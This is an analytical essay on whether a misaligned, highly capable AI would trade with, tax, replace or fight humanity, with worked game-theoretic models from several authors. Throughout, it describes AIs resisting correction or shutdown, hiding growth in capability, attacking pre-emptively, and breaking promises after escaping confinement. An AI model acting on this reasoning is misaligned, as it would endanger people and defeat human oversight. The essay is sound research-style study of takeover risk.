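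He is right that power and misalignment do not guarantee the worst. But the need for three conditions is less reassuring than it sounds, because two of them are likely to occur together. An AI strong enough to defy every government could probably also stop people from leaving. They would then depend entirely on its patience, and an AI with very profitable uses for stolen resources might not be patient enough.

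People may also fare badly short of catastrophe. Thompson writes that their welfare gets worse with each successive model. In the first, they sell zinc at the market price. In the next, they lose some of it to an AI that fears they will leave, and in the last, they pay taxes to an AI they can't escape. The last model fits this pattern less well, because if the AI is patient, people receive full payment and are as well off as when a government protected them. They fall to subsistence only if it is impatient. Still, in these models, avoiding catastrophe could mean living permanently under a rational autocrat.

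Mohseni applies a stricter standard than Thompson, who mainly asks when people would avoid losing everything. Mohseni asks when they would stay as well off as they were before AI. People who gave half their output to an AI might meet Thompson's standard but not Mohseni's. Mohseni concludes that, without alignment, people can meet the stricter standard only while the AI depends on what they supply or they can inflict large losses on it.

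All three of Thompson's models of an AI beyond punishment assume that it keeps wanting what people will produce. He defends this with comparative advantage, the idea that even an AI better at everything could gain by leaving some work to humans. Suppose the assumption fails, and after seizing the mines the AI could run them itself well enough to get 30 a period instead of 10. The patience threshold in the earlier example would rise from 0.67 to about 0.86. If the AI could get 40, it would do better to steal however patient it was. Payment in advance would fail too, because the AI would not pay people for zinc it could get just as cheaply without them.

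Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from them, though it might harm them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests humans could pay it to stop, but it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that wanted nothing they had.

Olson argues that hunter-gatherers had little or no reason to keep slaves, because a captive could not produce enough beyond his own food to make guarding him worthwhile. An AI would have just as little reason to keep people working if what they produced for it was worth less than the land and energy they used.

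## What happens when the AI no longer needs humans?

Thompson relies on comparative advantage, an idea from trade economics, when he assumes that people's work would stay valuable to a dominant AI. If he is right, premise 4 could hold even for an AI that does everything better than people. Premise 5 would also gain some support, since people would keep a place in at least one of Brin's arenas, the market.

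### Trading with someone who is better at everything

According to the theorem of comparative advantage, two producers can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, as long as they differ in how much of one thing they give up to make another. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either batch.

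Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. But in the 6 hours Freedonia takes to make 10 hot dogs, it could make 22.5 buns. Sylvania gives up only 15 buns to make 10 hot dogs, so it has a comparative advantage in hot dogs. Suppose each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

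In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) applies the theorem to workers and AI. In one of his examples, an AI would produce $1,000 of value in a one-hour medical appointment, while a human doctor would produce $200. The AI could produce $2,000 by using the same computing power for electrical engineering, so it makes sense to leave the appointment to the doctor, even though the AI is five times better at it.

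Many readers told Smith that computing power would become too cheap for this to matter. He answers that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society finds more valuable things for AI to do. However much computing power there is, using it for one task means not using it for another.

His argument has two limits. Comparative advantage ensures that some human work is worth buying, but not that it pays well. As *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out, people could keep an advantage in a handful of tasks but earn a fraction of today's wages. Smith also assumes that humans own the AI and receive its profits, though he worries that AIs might come to own themselves. So he is mostly describing an economy that people still control. An AI that could take control of that economy has options that his doctors and engineers do not.

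### When the land is worth more than the work

Smith allows one important exception. The doctor in his example keeps her job because the AI is short of computing power, which she does not need. But people and AI both need energy and land. Smith writes that if more energy were all it took to make more AI, it could make economic sense to starve people to get that energy. Something similar happened to horses. They were still good at pulling things after the car arrived, but the city land and human effort needed to keep them had become more valuable elsewhere.

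He thinks this outcome is unlikely for people. Computing power is limited by chip factories as well as energy, and the cost of those factories has tended to double every four years. He also expects governments to step in before people starve. When he reposted the essay two years later, he gave the exception more prominence and called for laws to stop data centres from using too much land and energy. Such laws might work well against a company, but they would not restrain an AI that no government could punish, which is the case premise 4 has to cover.

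Yudkowsky objects that the theorem assumes both sides will go on existing. It compares trading with not trading, and leaves out the possibility that one side takes the resources the other needs to survive. He notes that European settlers could have gained by trading with Native Americans, but the Native Americans' work wasn't necessarily worth more to the settlers than the land.

Suppose a woman lives on a plot of land that grows just enough to feed her. An AI could get 100 units of whatever it wants by covering the plot with solar panels, and her work is worth 5 units to it. The theorem of comparative advantage still holds, because the AI gains by buying her work for anything less than 5 as long as she is alive and has time to spare. But she can't save herself by accepting a lower wage, since even working for nothing she would bring the AI only 5 units, and taking the land would bring it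 100. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* likewise says that people in this position would have a comparative advantage "only in theory".

If the woman rents her plot, the AI can displace her without force by offering the landlord up to 100, which she can't match on a wage of 5. If she owns the plot and a court protects her, she can refuse to sell, or perhaps rent it out for nearly 100 and live on that income instead of wages.

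As Mohseni describes it, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal is that people and AIs accept a common law and that humanity as a whole live on income from what it owns, much as pensioners do. Mohseni replies that somebody has to enforce that law once people no longer can. If another AI enforces it, people's safety depends on whether that AI cares about them, and if the constraint is inside the AI itself, it is a form of alignment.

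Growth does not clearly help the woman either. Smith expects people in a very rich society to see $300 as a normal price for a haircut, so her wage might rise. But the discoveries that make the AI richer also give it better uses for land. If her work rose in value to 50 and her plot to 1,000, she would earn ten times as much and be no closer to affording the plot.

Wages might also give little warning. Smith summarises a model by Korinek and Suh in which skilled human work is a valuable complement to machines until they can do the last task. It then suddenly becomes a poor substitute for them, and wages drop abruptly, though not to zero. People who judged their security by their pay could therefore think they were indispensable until shortly before machines could replace them.

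### Replacing people

The AI in Thompson's third model chooses between trading with people, taxing them and stealing everything they have. In the earlier example, stealing everything got it 100 in the first period (S) and 10 in each later period (s), while taxing got it 40 in every period (T). It taxed people if its discount factor, δ, was at least about 0.67. Thompson did not give it the option of building machines to do people's work. The following calculation adds that option to his model. The calculation is not his, and its numbers are only illustrative.

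Suppose that replacing people costs the AI 150 once (K), and then brings it 60 in every later period (R). R can be larger than T because machines do not eat and the AI does not have to leave them a share of the output to keep them motivated. The AI also takes everything people have at the start, which covers part of the cost. Its three options are then worth:

- **Stealing:** S + δs/(1 − δ)
- **Taxing:** T/(1 − δ)
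- **Replacing:** S − K + δR/(1 − δ)

Setting the last two equal and solving for δ shows that replacing people is at least as good as taxing them when

δ ≥ (T + K − S)/(R + K − S)

With these numbers, that is 90/110, or about 0.82. The table gives the value of each option for an impatient, a fairly patient and a very patient AI.

| Discount factor | Stealing | Taxing | Replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
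| 0.5 | 110 | 80 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 130 | 160 | 130 |
| 0.9 | 190 | 400 | 490 |

So the AI taxes people only if its discount factor is between about 0.67 and 0.82. In Thompson's model, patience protects people, but here too much patience is as bad for them as too little, because a very patient AI will give up a lot now to get machines that will serve it better for ever. Thompson expects AIs to be much more patient than humans. If a period is a year, an AI with a discount factor of 0.82 would value £100 today as much as £122 in a year, and a more patient AI would replace people.

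The range in which taxing is best depends on what the machines cost and how much they bring the AI. If they brought it no more than 40 a period, replacing people would never be better than taxing them. If the cost of replacement fell from 150 to 100, the range would disappear, and the AI would either steal from people or replace them, however patient it was. If replacement cost 150, an AI with a discount factor of 0.8 would tax people, since taxing is worth 200 to it and replacing them is worth 190. If the cost fell to 130, replacing them would be worth 210, so the AI would do that instead. People might therefore live under this AI for decades and then lose everything because replacing them became cheaper, even though the AI's goals and patience had stayed the same.

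The AI might also spend its own resources on reducing the cost of replacing humans. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI with a strong goal of preserving itself may find it rational to end its dependence on humans. People who supply its electricity can also cut it off, so replacing them gives it security as well as income. The AI might then pay for machines even if they did the work somewhat worse than people. On this argument, a mutually beneficial deal would probably last only until the AI was able to take over. An AI that didn't expect to be switched off, or didn't much mind being switched off, would have less reason to replace people quickly.

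### How much must the AI need people?

An AI could be brilliant at physics and still rely on people to mine its copper. Mohseni therefore treats capability and independence from humans as separate quantities. He also considers a case more favourable to people than theft, in which they reach a peaceful bargain with an AI, and asks whether the bargain leaves them better off than before AI.

In his model there is one unit of resources, of which people get a share x and the AI gets the rest. People's payoff is

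1 − e^(−hx)

where h is how productive resources are in human hands. The payoff rises quickly at first and then levels off, much as a first meal matters more to a hungry man than a fourth. Before AI, people have all the resources and h is 1, so their payoff is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If AI technology raises h to 10, people need only a tenth of the resources to get the same payoff, because 10 × 0.1 = 1.

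If people cooperate, the AI's output is κ(1 − x), where κ is its capability, measured as output per unit of resources. People can cooperate only if they get enough to keep their labour, institutions and infrastructure going. Suppose this takes a share x of at least 0.05. If they get less, the AI produces only a fraction θ of what it otherwise could, where θ is its independence from humans.

An AI that cares nothing for people can take all the resources and produce κθ by itself, or make a deal and produce κ(1 − x). The deal is better for it only if x is less than 1 − θ. People, for their part, are better off than before AI only if x is more than 0.1. A deal that benefits both is therefore possible only if θ is less than 0.9. In general, the condition is

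θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

where x̄ is the share people need to do their part and x_h is the share that makes them as well off as they were before AI. An AI that could produce 80 per cent of its full output alone would give up as much as 20 per cent of the resources to keep people's help, which is twice what they need. An AI that could produce 95 per cent alone would give up at most 5 per cent, which is half of what they need.

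This condition does not depend on the AI's capability, because capability multiplies what the AI gets with people and without them by the same amount. An AI a thousand times more capable would offer people just as large a share if it needed them just as much. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power behind AI still requires humans, as well as how capable AI is. He assumes, but does not prove, that independence grows with capability. He accepts that the AI's dependence on people might not end if new tasks for them kept appearing.

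Comparative advantage implies only that people add something to the AI's output, so that θ is below 1. To be as well off as before, people have to add more than the share of resources they need, which is 10 per cent in this example.

Meeting the condition makes a good deal possible, but people may still get a bad one. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it will pay people only enough to keep them working, unless they would get more without a deal. A share of 0.05 gives them a payoff of about 0.39, roughly 62 per cent of what they had before AI. They would accept that if they would get even less without a deal, for example because the AI would outbid them for land and energy. This can happen even if the AI depends on people completely.

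People's second source of leverage is the damage they could do to the AI if bargaining failed. Mohseni measures this damage, γ, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources and people's full help. It raises the most the AI will give up from 1 − θ to 1 − θ + γ. Once the AI is fully independent, θ is 1, and people can keep their tenth only if they could destroy more than a tenth of that output. Suppose they could destroy a fifth of it today. If the AI's output grew tenfold and the amount they could destroy stayed the same, they could destroy only a fiftieth.

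Mohseni doesn't count a relationship that rests on threats alone as mutually beneficial, since the AI would do better if there were no people. Such a relationship is also a poor basis for Brin's prediction, because the AI would have good reason to look for a way to disarm people.

Mohseni adds that people have leverage only if the AI cannot replace them with other humans. If several groups can supply what it needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. The only company that could make a crucial machine might hold out for a high price, but a million people who could all label photographs could not. In one of his examples, a small group that controls the AI's computing supply stays better off than before AI until θ passes 0.92, even if the AI cares nothing for anyone. For the rest of the population to stay better off, the AI must already care a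 good deal when θ is 0.5. He attributes this gap to his assumptions that the rest have less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict. These assumptions are plausible, and if they are right, the only humans who keep a place in the AI's economy might be a few owners of chip factories.

### How much would an independent AI have to care?

When an AI no longer needs people and they can no longer hurt it, only its concern for them can protect them. Mohseni represents this concern with a number α between 0 and 1. The AI's payoff is (1 − α) times its own output plus α times the human payoff, so an AI with α = 0 cares only about its own goal and one with α = 1 cares only about people.

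Suppose the AI also has all the bargaining power. It will give people a little more only if the benefit to them, weighted by α, is at least as large as the loss to its own goal, weighted by 1 − α. When people have a tenth of the resources and h is 10, each extra unit of resources benefits them at a rate of 10/e, or about 3.68. It costs the AI κ units of output. So the AI will let people have their tenth only if

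α × 3.68 ≥ (1 − α) × κ

which rearranges to

α ≥ κ/(κ + 3.68)

The required alignment is about 0.73 for an AI with a capability of 10 and about 0.996 for one with a capability of 1,000. A fairer bargain would lower the second figure only slightly, because Mohseni also proves a minimum that applies however the two sides divide the gains. With these numbers, that minimum is about 0.994.

These figures depend on our choice of units, which is a matter of convention because there is no natural way to compare a paperclip with a unit of human welfare. If we counted paperclips in thousands, a capability of 1,000 would become 1, and the same AI would need an alignment of only about 0.21. The figures therefore don't mean that an AI has to be 99.6 per cent good. But once we fix the units, the required alignment rises towards 1 as capability grows.

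The rise also depends on the assumption that the AI's goal is insatiable, meaning that more resources always help to achieve it, as with making as many paperclips as possible. A goal such as proving one particular theorem is satiable, because beyond some point more resources add little or nothing. Mohseni assumes that as capability grows, the value of an extra unit of resources to the AI, relative to its value to people, increases without limit.

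This could be false even for a paperclip maximiser, because people might come to need fewer resources. If human productivity rose to 1,000 along with the AI's capability, people would need only a thousandth of the resources, and the required alignment would still be 0.73. Mohseni accepts this but doubts that it would continue for long, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts only so far. He also points out that needing few resources wouldn't help people if the AI gave their welfare no weight, because it would lose something by supporting them and gain nothing.

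### AIs that want little

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) is more hopeful about AIs that do not share our goals. He proposes giving them legal freedoms so that they can pursue their goals openly and have less reason to deceive us. Mohseni reports two of Barnett's arguments. One is that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. The other is that an AI would need few resources to keep people content if they wanted only goods to consume, so an AI with a limited goal would gain little by hurting them.

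Both points have some merit. An AI that depends on miners may want to force them to work, but one that mines with robots has no such motive. Keeping people alive also takes little energy by the standards of a very advanced AI. Yudkowsky, who is pessimistic about AI, calculates that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for all of humanity. That is a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which is less than a billionth of what the Sun gives off.

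A satiable goal also makes an AI much more cautious. The paperclip maximiser in the earlier example expected a successful takeover to yield four times as many paperclips as trading, so it was willing to try once its chance of success passed 25 per cent. Suppose another AI could get 99.9 per cent of what it wanted while leaving people alone, and the last 0.1 per cent by taking the Earth. If it would lose everything by failing, it would try only if its chance of success was above 99.9 per cent. Such an AI might leave people in peace without caring about them.

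Yudkowsky doubts that a superintelligent AI would leave humans the sunlight they need. He argues that asking an AI that has surrounded the Sun with solar panels to let sunlight reach the Earth is like asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he has no reason to give it to you. You couldn't earn the $77 by selling him a biscuit either, if he could buy the same biscuit for less elsewhere. An AI that always has a use for more energy will want the Earth's sunlight however much it already has.

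He gives several reasons to expect such AIs. If a company built an AI that escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that solve very hard problems, and he argues that training for this makes AIs persistent. He compares them to the chess program Stockfish, which has no emotions but fights for every pawn because that is part of being good at winning.

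The comparison supports only part of his conclusion. Stockfish is relentless within a game, but it gets no extra credit for winning by a larger margin, and it doesn't try to acquire more chessboards. An AI can persist at a task without seeking unlimited resources, just as a plumber can spend all night on a difficult leak and then go home. Companies have an obvious reason to want AIs that finish hard tasks, but much less reason to want AIs that keep collecting energy afterwards.

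Another of Yudkowsky's arguments is harder to answer. He suggests that the easiest way for a lazy AI to get what it wants might be to build an AI that isn't lazy. Bostrom describes a similar problem, in which an AI that wants 32 paperclips uses spare resources to keep counting them. A limited goal is not enough to make an AI safe. The AI would also have to limit the means it uses to reach that goal, and it may be possible to build one that does.

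Mohseni's simulations suggest that a great deal depends on whether the value of the AI's goal grows with its capability. He solved his model for thousands of combinations of its parameters. In one group of these, the AI hardly needed people and had strong bargaining power, while people would lose heavily in a conflict. The median required alignment in this group was 0.98 when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability and 0.51 when it did not. These medians depend on the ranges he chose for the parameters and are not forecasts.

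Mohseni agrees with Barnett about people who want only consumption. But people may also want to be able to correct an AI, for instance by changing its instructions or switching it off. An AI that wants nothing more than to finish a long proof has a reason to resist this, because someone might switch it off halfway through. In a separate version of his model, people keep this ability, when the AI has all the bargaining power, only if

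α ≥ ρg/(ρg + c)

Here ρ is the probability that people would use their control to correct the AI, g is how fully the AI would otherwise achieve its goal, on a scale from 0 to 1, and c is the weight people give to control compared with consumption. Suppose the AI would otherwise achieve its goal completely (g = 1) and people care equally about control and consumption (c = 0.5). The AI would then need an alignment of at least 0.67 to let people correct it if they were certain to do so, and at least 0.17 if the chance were one in ten.

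This requirement does not grow with the AI's capability, so it is less demanding than the one for insatiable goals. But an AI that did not meet it could leave people well fed and comfortable while permanently removing their power to refuse. This would be domination, even though Barnett would be right that the AI had no reason to starve anyone.

### Avoiding people or ignoring them

Some writers think an independent AI would leave Earth. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* argues that AI does best in a cold vacuum and would prefer space, so it has no reason to compete with us for a warm, wet planet. Mohseni agrees that people would lose nothing if an AI could get all it wanted without taking anything of theirs. But an AI with an insatiable goal would want Earth's resources as well as those of space.

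In *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, Kiel Brennan-Marquez hopes that an AI would cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them, and he bases this hope largely on how species treat one another. Humans could probably wipe out bees but have good reason to protect them because they pollinate crops. We could perhaps wipe out jellyfish too, but it is easier to swim somewhere else. We ignore most plankton. He thinks clever bees, jellyfish or plankton that worried about the rise of humans 12,000 years ago would have overestimated the danger.

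He also answers the objection that an AI would be far more powerful than any species has been. He argues that greater capability would make it easier for an AI to eliminate people, but also easier to cooperate with them or avoid them, so we have no reason to expect elimination to become more likely relative to the other two.

This reply omits what the AI gives up by leaving people where they are. A more capable AI might find it easier to build its factories around our cities, but the land under the cities would also be worth more to it. In the example of the woman and her plot, the AI gives up the 100 units it could have made there by avoiding her, and that loss grows as the AI finds better uses for land. If the AI's goal is satiable, the loss may stop growing, in which case Brennan-Marquez's argument is much stronger.

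The species he mentions are also a favourable sample. Most plankton live in water that we have no other use for. Species that live where people want to farm have often done much worse, and Brennan-Marquez himself mentions the plants and animals of the rainforest. He accepts that an indifferent AI might end human civilisation, for example by turning the Earth into a perfect sphere for an experiment in astrophysics. But he thinks many other goals, such as mastering Go, would hardly affect us. That is true if the AI is satisfied at some point with how well it plays, but an AI that always wants to play better could use the whole planet for computers.

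Bees may be safe only while nothing else does their job as well as they do. Mohseni notes that the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. He also writes that nearly all complex cells keep mitochondria, but the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had done.

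Brennan-Marquez suggests that an AI might keep people in case they became useful later. That possibility gives it a reason to keep some humans, but perhaps not all eight billion, just as a seed bank can preserve a variety of wheat with a few packets in a freezer.

He also considers whether an AI would domesticate us. He finds the word jarring but doubts that the result would be a catastrophe, since a pet Bengal cat never has to look for food and may live better than it would in the wild. People might live well as an AI's pets, or as neighbours it never thought about. But a cat doesn't compete with its owner under shared rules, and it has no legal recourse against him. People could likewise live in comfort for centuries without keeping the place in the arenas that Premise 5 requires.

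## Why might an AI and humans fight when both would gain from a deal?

Suppose an AI still needs people, or people could still do it serious harm, so that some deal would leave both sides better off than a fight. Brin expects a capable AI to notice this sort of gain. But noticing the gain may not be enough to secure it. People still go to war, even though they have known for centuries that war destroys much of what they fight over.

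In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why rational leaders who take all the losses of war into account would ever fight. He sets aside irrational leaders and those who enjoy the benefits of war while others suffer the harm. However a war ends, both sides would have done better to agree on the same result beforehand and avoid the losses of fighting. So expecting to gain more than they lose doesn't explain why leaders fight. Nor does the lack of a world government to stop them explain why they would choose war over a deal that is better for both sides.

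A simple example shows why a deal should be possible. Humans and an AI both want 100 units of resources. Each side would lose 10 units by fighting, and the winner would take all 100. If humans have a 70 per cent chance of winning, they can expect 70 − 10 = 60 units from war, and the AI can expect 30 − 10 = 20. The AI would therefore do better than war under any deal that leaves it more than 20, which means humans could get up to 80. Both sides gain from any deal that gives humans between 60 and 80 units.

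Fearon finds three things that could still prevent a deal: the sides may hide what they know about their own strength, they may be unable to promise to keep the deal, or what they both want may be impossible to divide.

### Hidden strength and stakes that cannot be divided

In the example, both sides agree about who would probably win. Suppose instead that humans put their own chance at 70 per cent, while the AI puts its own at 60 per cent. Humans will refuse any share below 60. The AI now expects 60 − 10 = 50 from war, so it will not let humans have more than 50. No deal satisfies both. With these costs, that happens whenever the two estimates add to more than 120 per cent.

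The two sides could try to compare their evidence, but each can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other. Proving a strength may also mean giving it up. An AI that had found a way into an army's computers could prove it only by showing people the flaw, which they could then repair. Without that proof, people couldn't tell it from an AI that had found nothing and made the same claim.

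Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's theory to AIs with roughly human levels of power and expects this problem to be unusually bad. Multiple-choice tests don't measure how likely an AI is to win a war. The two sides would have no earlier wars to learn from, and some human weapons, such as biological ones, might not harm an AI. He also expects many people to be overconfident because they can only imagine an AI as a docile servant.

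Some of these difficulties make the odds uncertain without making the two sides disagree about them. If neither side had any idea who would win, both might estimate their chances at 50 per cent, and they could still make a deal. Goldstein accepts this, but thinks that AIs and humans may analyse the same evidence so differently that their estimates diverge. A very capable AI might estimate the odds well, but that would help only if people believed its estimate.

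Indivisible stakes are a less convincing cause of war. Fearon gives the example of which prince sits on the throne of Spain. Two princes can't split a throne, but one could pay the other to give up his claim, or they could draw lots. An AI's off-switch looks similar, because people either can turn the AI off or can't. The two sides could draw lots here too, with each side's odds matching its chance of winning a war, and avoid the destruction. But the loser might fight rather than accept the result. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side can't trust the other to keep it.

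### When the weaker side is getting stronger

A commitment problem can cause a war even if both sides know the odds exactly. Suppose humans have a 70 per cent chance of winning today but will have only a 10 per cent chance in a few years, because the AI is improving. The AI promises that if humans leave it alone, they can always have 65 of the 100 units. Humans expect only 60 from fighting today, and the AI would keep 35 instead of the 20 it expects from war.

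But once the AI is stronger, it will expect 90 − 10 = 80 from war. It will then have no reason to let humans have more than 20, so its promise of 65 is not credible. Humans may have to accept even less than 20, because they will expect nothing from a war. Humans who foresee this may attack while they can still win, although both sides would have preferred the deal.

Giving humans more today may not be enough to prevent a war. Suppose there are 100 units to divide in each of two years, and a war in the first year would settle who gets everything in both. Humans' chance of winning drops from 70 per cent to 10 per cent after the first year, and each side loses 10 units by fighting. If humans fight at once, they expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If they wait, they can get at most 100 in the first year and 20 in the second, so they would do better to fight even if the AI gave them everything it could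 today. A binding promise of 67 a year would solve the problem, because humans would get 134 and the AI 66, compared with the 130 and 50 they expect from war.

A deal is easier to reach when the change in power is smaller. If humans' chance of winning fell only to 50 per cent, they could count on at least 40 in the second year, because fighting then would get them that much on average. The AI could persuade them to wait by giving them a little over 90 in the first year. Goldstein cites a later argument by Fearon that rational sides may be able to bargain their way through a gradual change in power, which makes sudden changes the most dangerous.

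He expects sudden changes with AI. AIs sometimes gain new abilities abruptly as developers train them with more data and computing power, and AIs that help improve AI could speed this up. He compares the danger to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. An AI that expected people to attack to stop it from becoming more powerful might strike first, or hide how fast it was improving.

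A deal could instead stop the AI from getting stronger. If humans' chance of winning stayed at 70 per cent, the AI would keep its promise to leave them 65, because it would get 35 from the deal and expect only 20 from war. Goldstein recommends limits on how quickly AIs improve. But he thinks the two sides would find it hard to agree on such limits, since any improvement that people allowed would shift power towards the AI. Countries have the same difficulty when they bargain over high ground like the Golan Heights, which gives a military advantage to whoever holds it.

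The AI would also have to trust people. If it accepted an off-switch in return for a promise that nobody would use it without good reason, people would gain power over the AI and could later break the promise. If it agreed to a limit on its improvement, people would need a way to check that it was obeying the limit, and the AI would need a way to be sure that people would not use its weakness to demand more.

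### Would legal rights make a deal possible?

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that present law makes conflict more likely because it treats an AI as its owner's property. If a company owns an AI whose goals overlap with its own by 40 per cent, it has good reason to replace that AI with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent, and the police and courts would support the company. The AI therefore has reason to resist. The company would gain most of the benefit of shutting it down, but the AI might retaliate against everyone. This is close to the case that Fearon set aside, in which the people who choose a conflict do not suffer all the harm it causes.

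Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs:

| | Humans leave the AI alone | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI leaves humans alone** | 3,000 each | AI 0, humans 5,000 |
| **The AI attacks** | AI 5,000, humans 0 | 1,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack, and each gets a payoff of 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. An attack here means trying to disable the other side permanently, since a lesser attack would invite revenge. Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects people to delete it and has nothing more to lose.

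Salib and Goldstein think that giving AIs a right not to be deleted, while still letting their owners put them to work, is too fragile an arrangement. The AI would rebel unless it got more than 1,000 by obeying, and humans would not bother exploiting it unless they got more than 3,000. If humans get 5,000 by dominating an AI that doesn't fight back, they can give it 1,500 and satisfy both conditions. If they get only 3,999, no transfer can satisfy both, because giving the AI more than 1,000 leaves humans with less than 3,000. Any protection for the AI also leaves humans with less, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it later.

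Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can. They do not expect a contract against attacking each other to work, because no court would be left to enforce it if the AI overthrew humanity. Courts could enforce smaller deals, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. Once people had provided the computing time, the two sides could agree on another vaccine.

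In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, while a surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker but ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it would have gained by attacking at the start. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and suggest that including it would only increase the number of trades needed.

That is true only if the AI is patient enough. An endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor from one trade to the next. For this to be at least 5,000, δ must be at least 0.9994. At 0.999, no number of trades would be enough, because even an endless series is worth only 3,000. The annual discount factor the AI would need depends on how often the two sides trade. It is about 0.80 with one trade a day and about 0.97 with one a week. The condition would be easier to meet if trade became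 more valuable over time. But an AI that expected to need people for only another year would have much less to lose by attacking.

Even if trade is worth more than a surprise attack, each side has to believe that the other will trade. A side that keeps trading while the other attacks gets nothing, while one that attacks as well gets 1,000. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, each should trade only if it thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that the other will too. If trade is worth 10,000, a 17 per cent chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could give AIs rights while the AIs are still weak enough to exploit. People would give something up by doing so, which would help to convince later AIs that they meant to cooperate.

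Some evidence suggests that trade makes people less willing to fight. Salib and Goldstein cite a study which found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading with each other. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make it more plausible that small deals can reduce the risk of large conflicts. But both studies are about human groups, neither of which could expect to become so powerful that it no longer needed to worry about the other.

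A fight might also be hard to limit once it began. Goldstein points out that human enemies sometimes keep a war from spreading by respecting boundaries that each side sees and expects the other to see, such as a coastline or the rule against using nuclear weapons. An AI might have no cities or civilians, so the two sides could not limit the war by sparing each other's. He suggests giving AIs territory of their own, partly to create such boundaries.

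### The most capable AIs

Salib and Goldstein make an exception for the most capable AIs. If an AI could defeat humanity at almost no cost or risk, and could do everything it wanted without human work, it would have no reason to respect anyone's contracts. Giving it rights would make no difference. "We are dead either way," they write. They think an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to reach this point, partly because people could destroy valuable resources even while losing a war, and partly because of comparative advantage.

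They also see that rights could help an AI reach it. An AI with moderate power might trade peacefully, use its earnings to become stronger, and attack once it no longer needed to trade. They propose laws against AIs improving themselves without human oversight, with penalties large enough to outweigh the advantage of breaking them. They also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced computer chips if an AI attacked, since this might hurt the AI much more than it would hurt people.

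These measures could make an attack less attractive, but people would need to put them in place before the AI became strong enough to prevent that. Until then, the problem of shifting power remains. Salib and Goldstein think contract rights avoid it because trade benefits both sides. But in the earlier example, both sides also gained from peace, and humans still had reason to attack because they expected to lose their share later. Trade removes that reason only if it is valuable enough to humans and the AI will still want to trade once it is stronger.

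Barnett, who wants to give AIs legal freedoms, is more optimistic. He argues that agents with very unequal power can compromise under a shared system of law instead of fighting. People often do this. Salib and Goldstein note that American courts enforce contracts for immigrants who cannot vote in most elections, and that few governments tax such people so heavily that their contracts become worthless.

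Mohseni's reply to Hanson, that somebody has to be able to enforce the law, applies here too. An immigrant can rely on a contract with a large company because the state is stronger than the company. Law could help people and AIs build trust while neither could overpower the other, and it might delay a conflict for a long time. But it could not bind an AI that was able to take over the courts.

### Can a more intelligent AI make a promise that people can trust?

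An intelligent AI would understand why people distrust it, and might look for a way to commit itself to keeping a deal. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot make. For example, two AIs might inspect each other's programs to check that each would keep its word. They might even simulate a war and agree to accept the result, to avoid the losses of a real one. But people may not understand an AI's program well enough to check whether it would keep its word.

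Some people hope that an AI would keep its promises because it had a better theory of rational choice. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens at different times, so one needs help today and the other tomorrow. Once the first farmer has been helped, he gains nothing by returning the help. If the second farmer expects this, she won't help him, and both lose their harvests. Some decision theorists argue that a rational agent would return the help, because being the kind of agent who does so persuades others to help. An AI that reasoned this way might keep a promise to humans even after they had lost the power to punish it.

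Some AI safety researchers think this hope rests on a misunderstanding, because such an AI would still care only about its goal, such as making paperclips. It would keep a promise only if people's decision to trust it depended on whether it would keep its word. Suppose people have locked the AI in an isolated computer, and it offers them half of the universe's resources if they let it out. They can't tell whether it is honest, so they put the chance at 50 per cent. They release it because they think those odds are better than what they would get from the next AI. But they would have released a dishonest AI for the same reason, so the AI loses nothing by breaking its promise, and gets twice as many paperclips.

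An AI does better by keeping its promise only if people are more than twice as likely to release an honest AI as a dishonest one. Let f be the probability that they release an AI that would keep its promise, and t the probability that they release one that would break it. An AI that keeps its promise gets half the resources if released, so it expects 50f percent of them. One that breaks its promise gets all of them, so it expects 100t percent. Keeping the promise is better only if 50f is more than 100t, which means f must be more than twice t.

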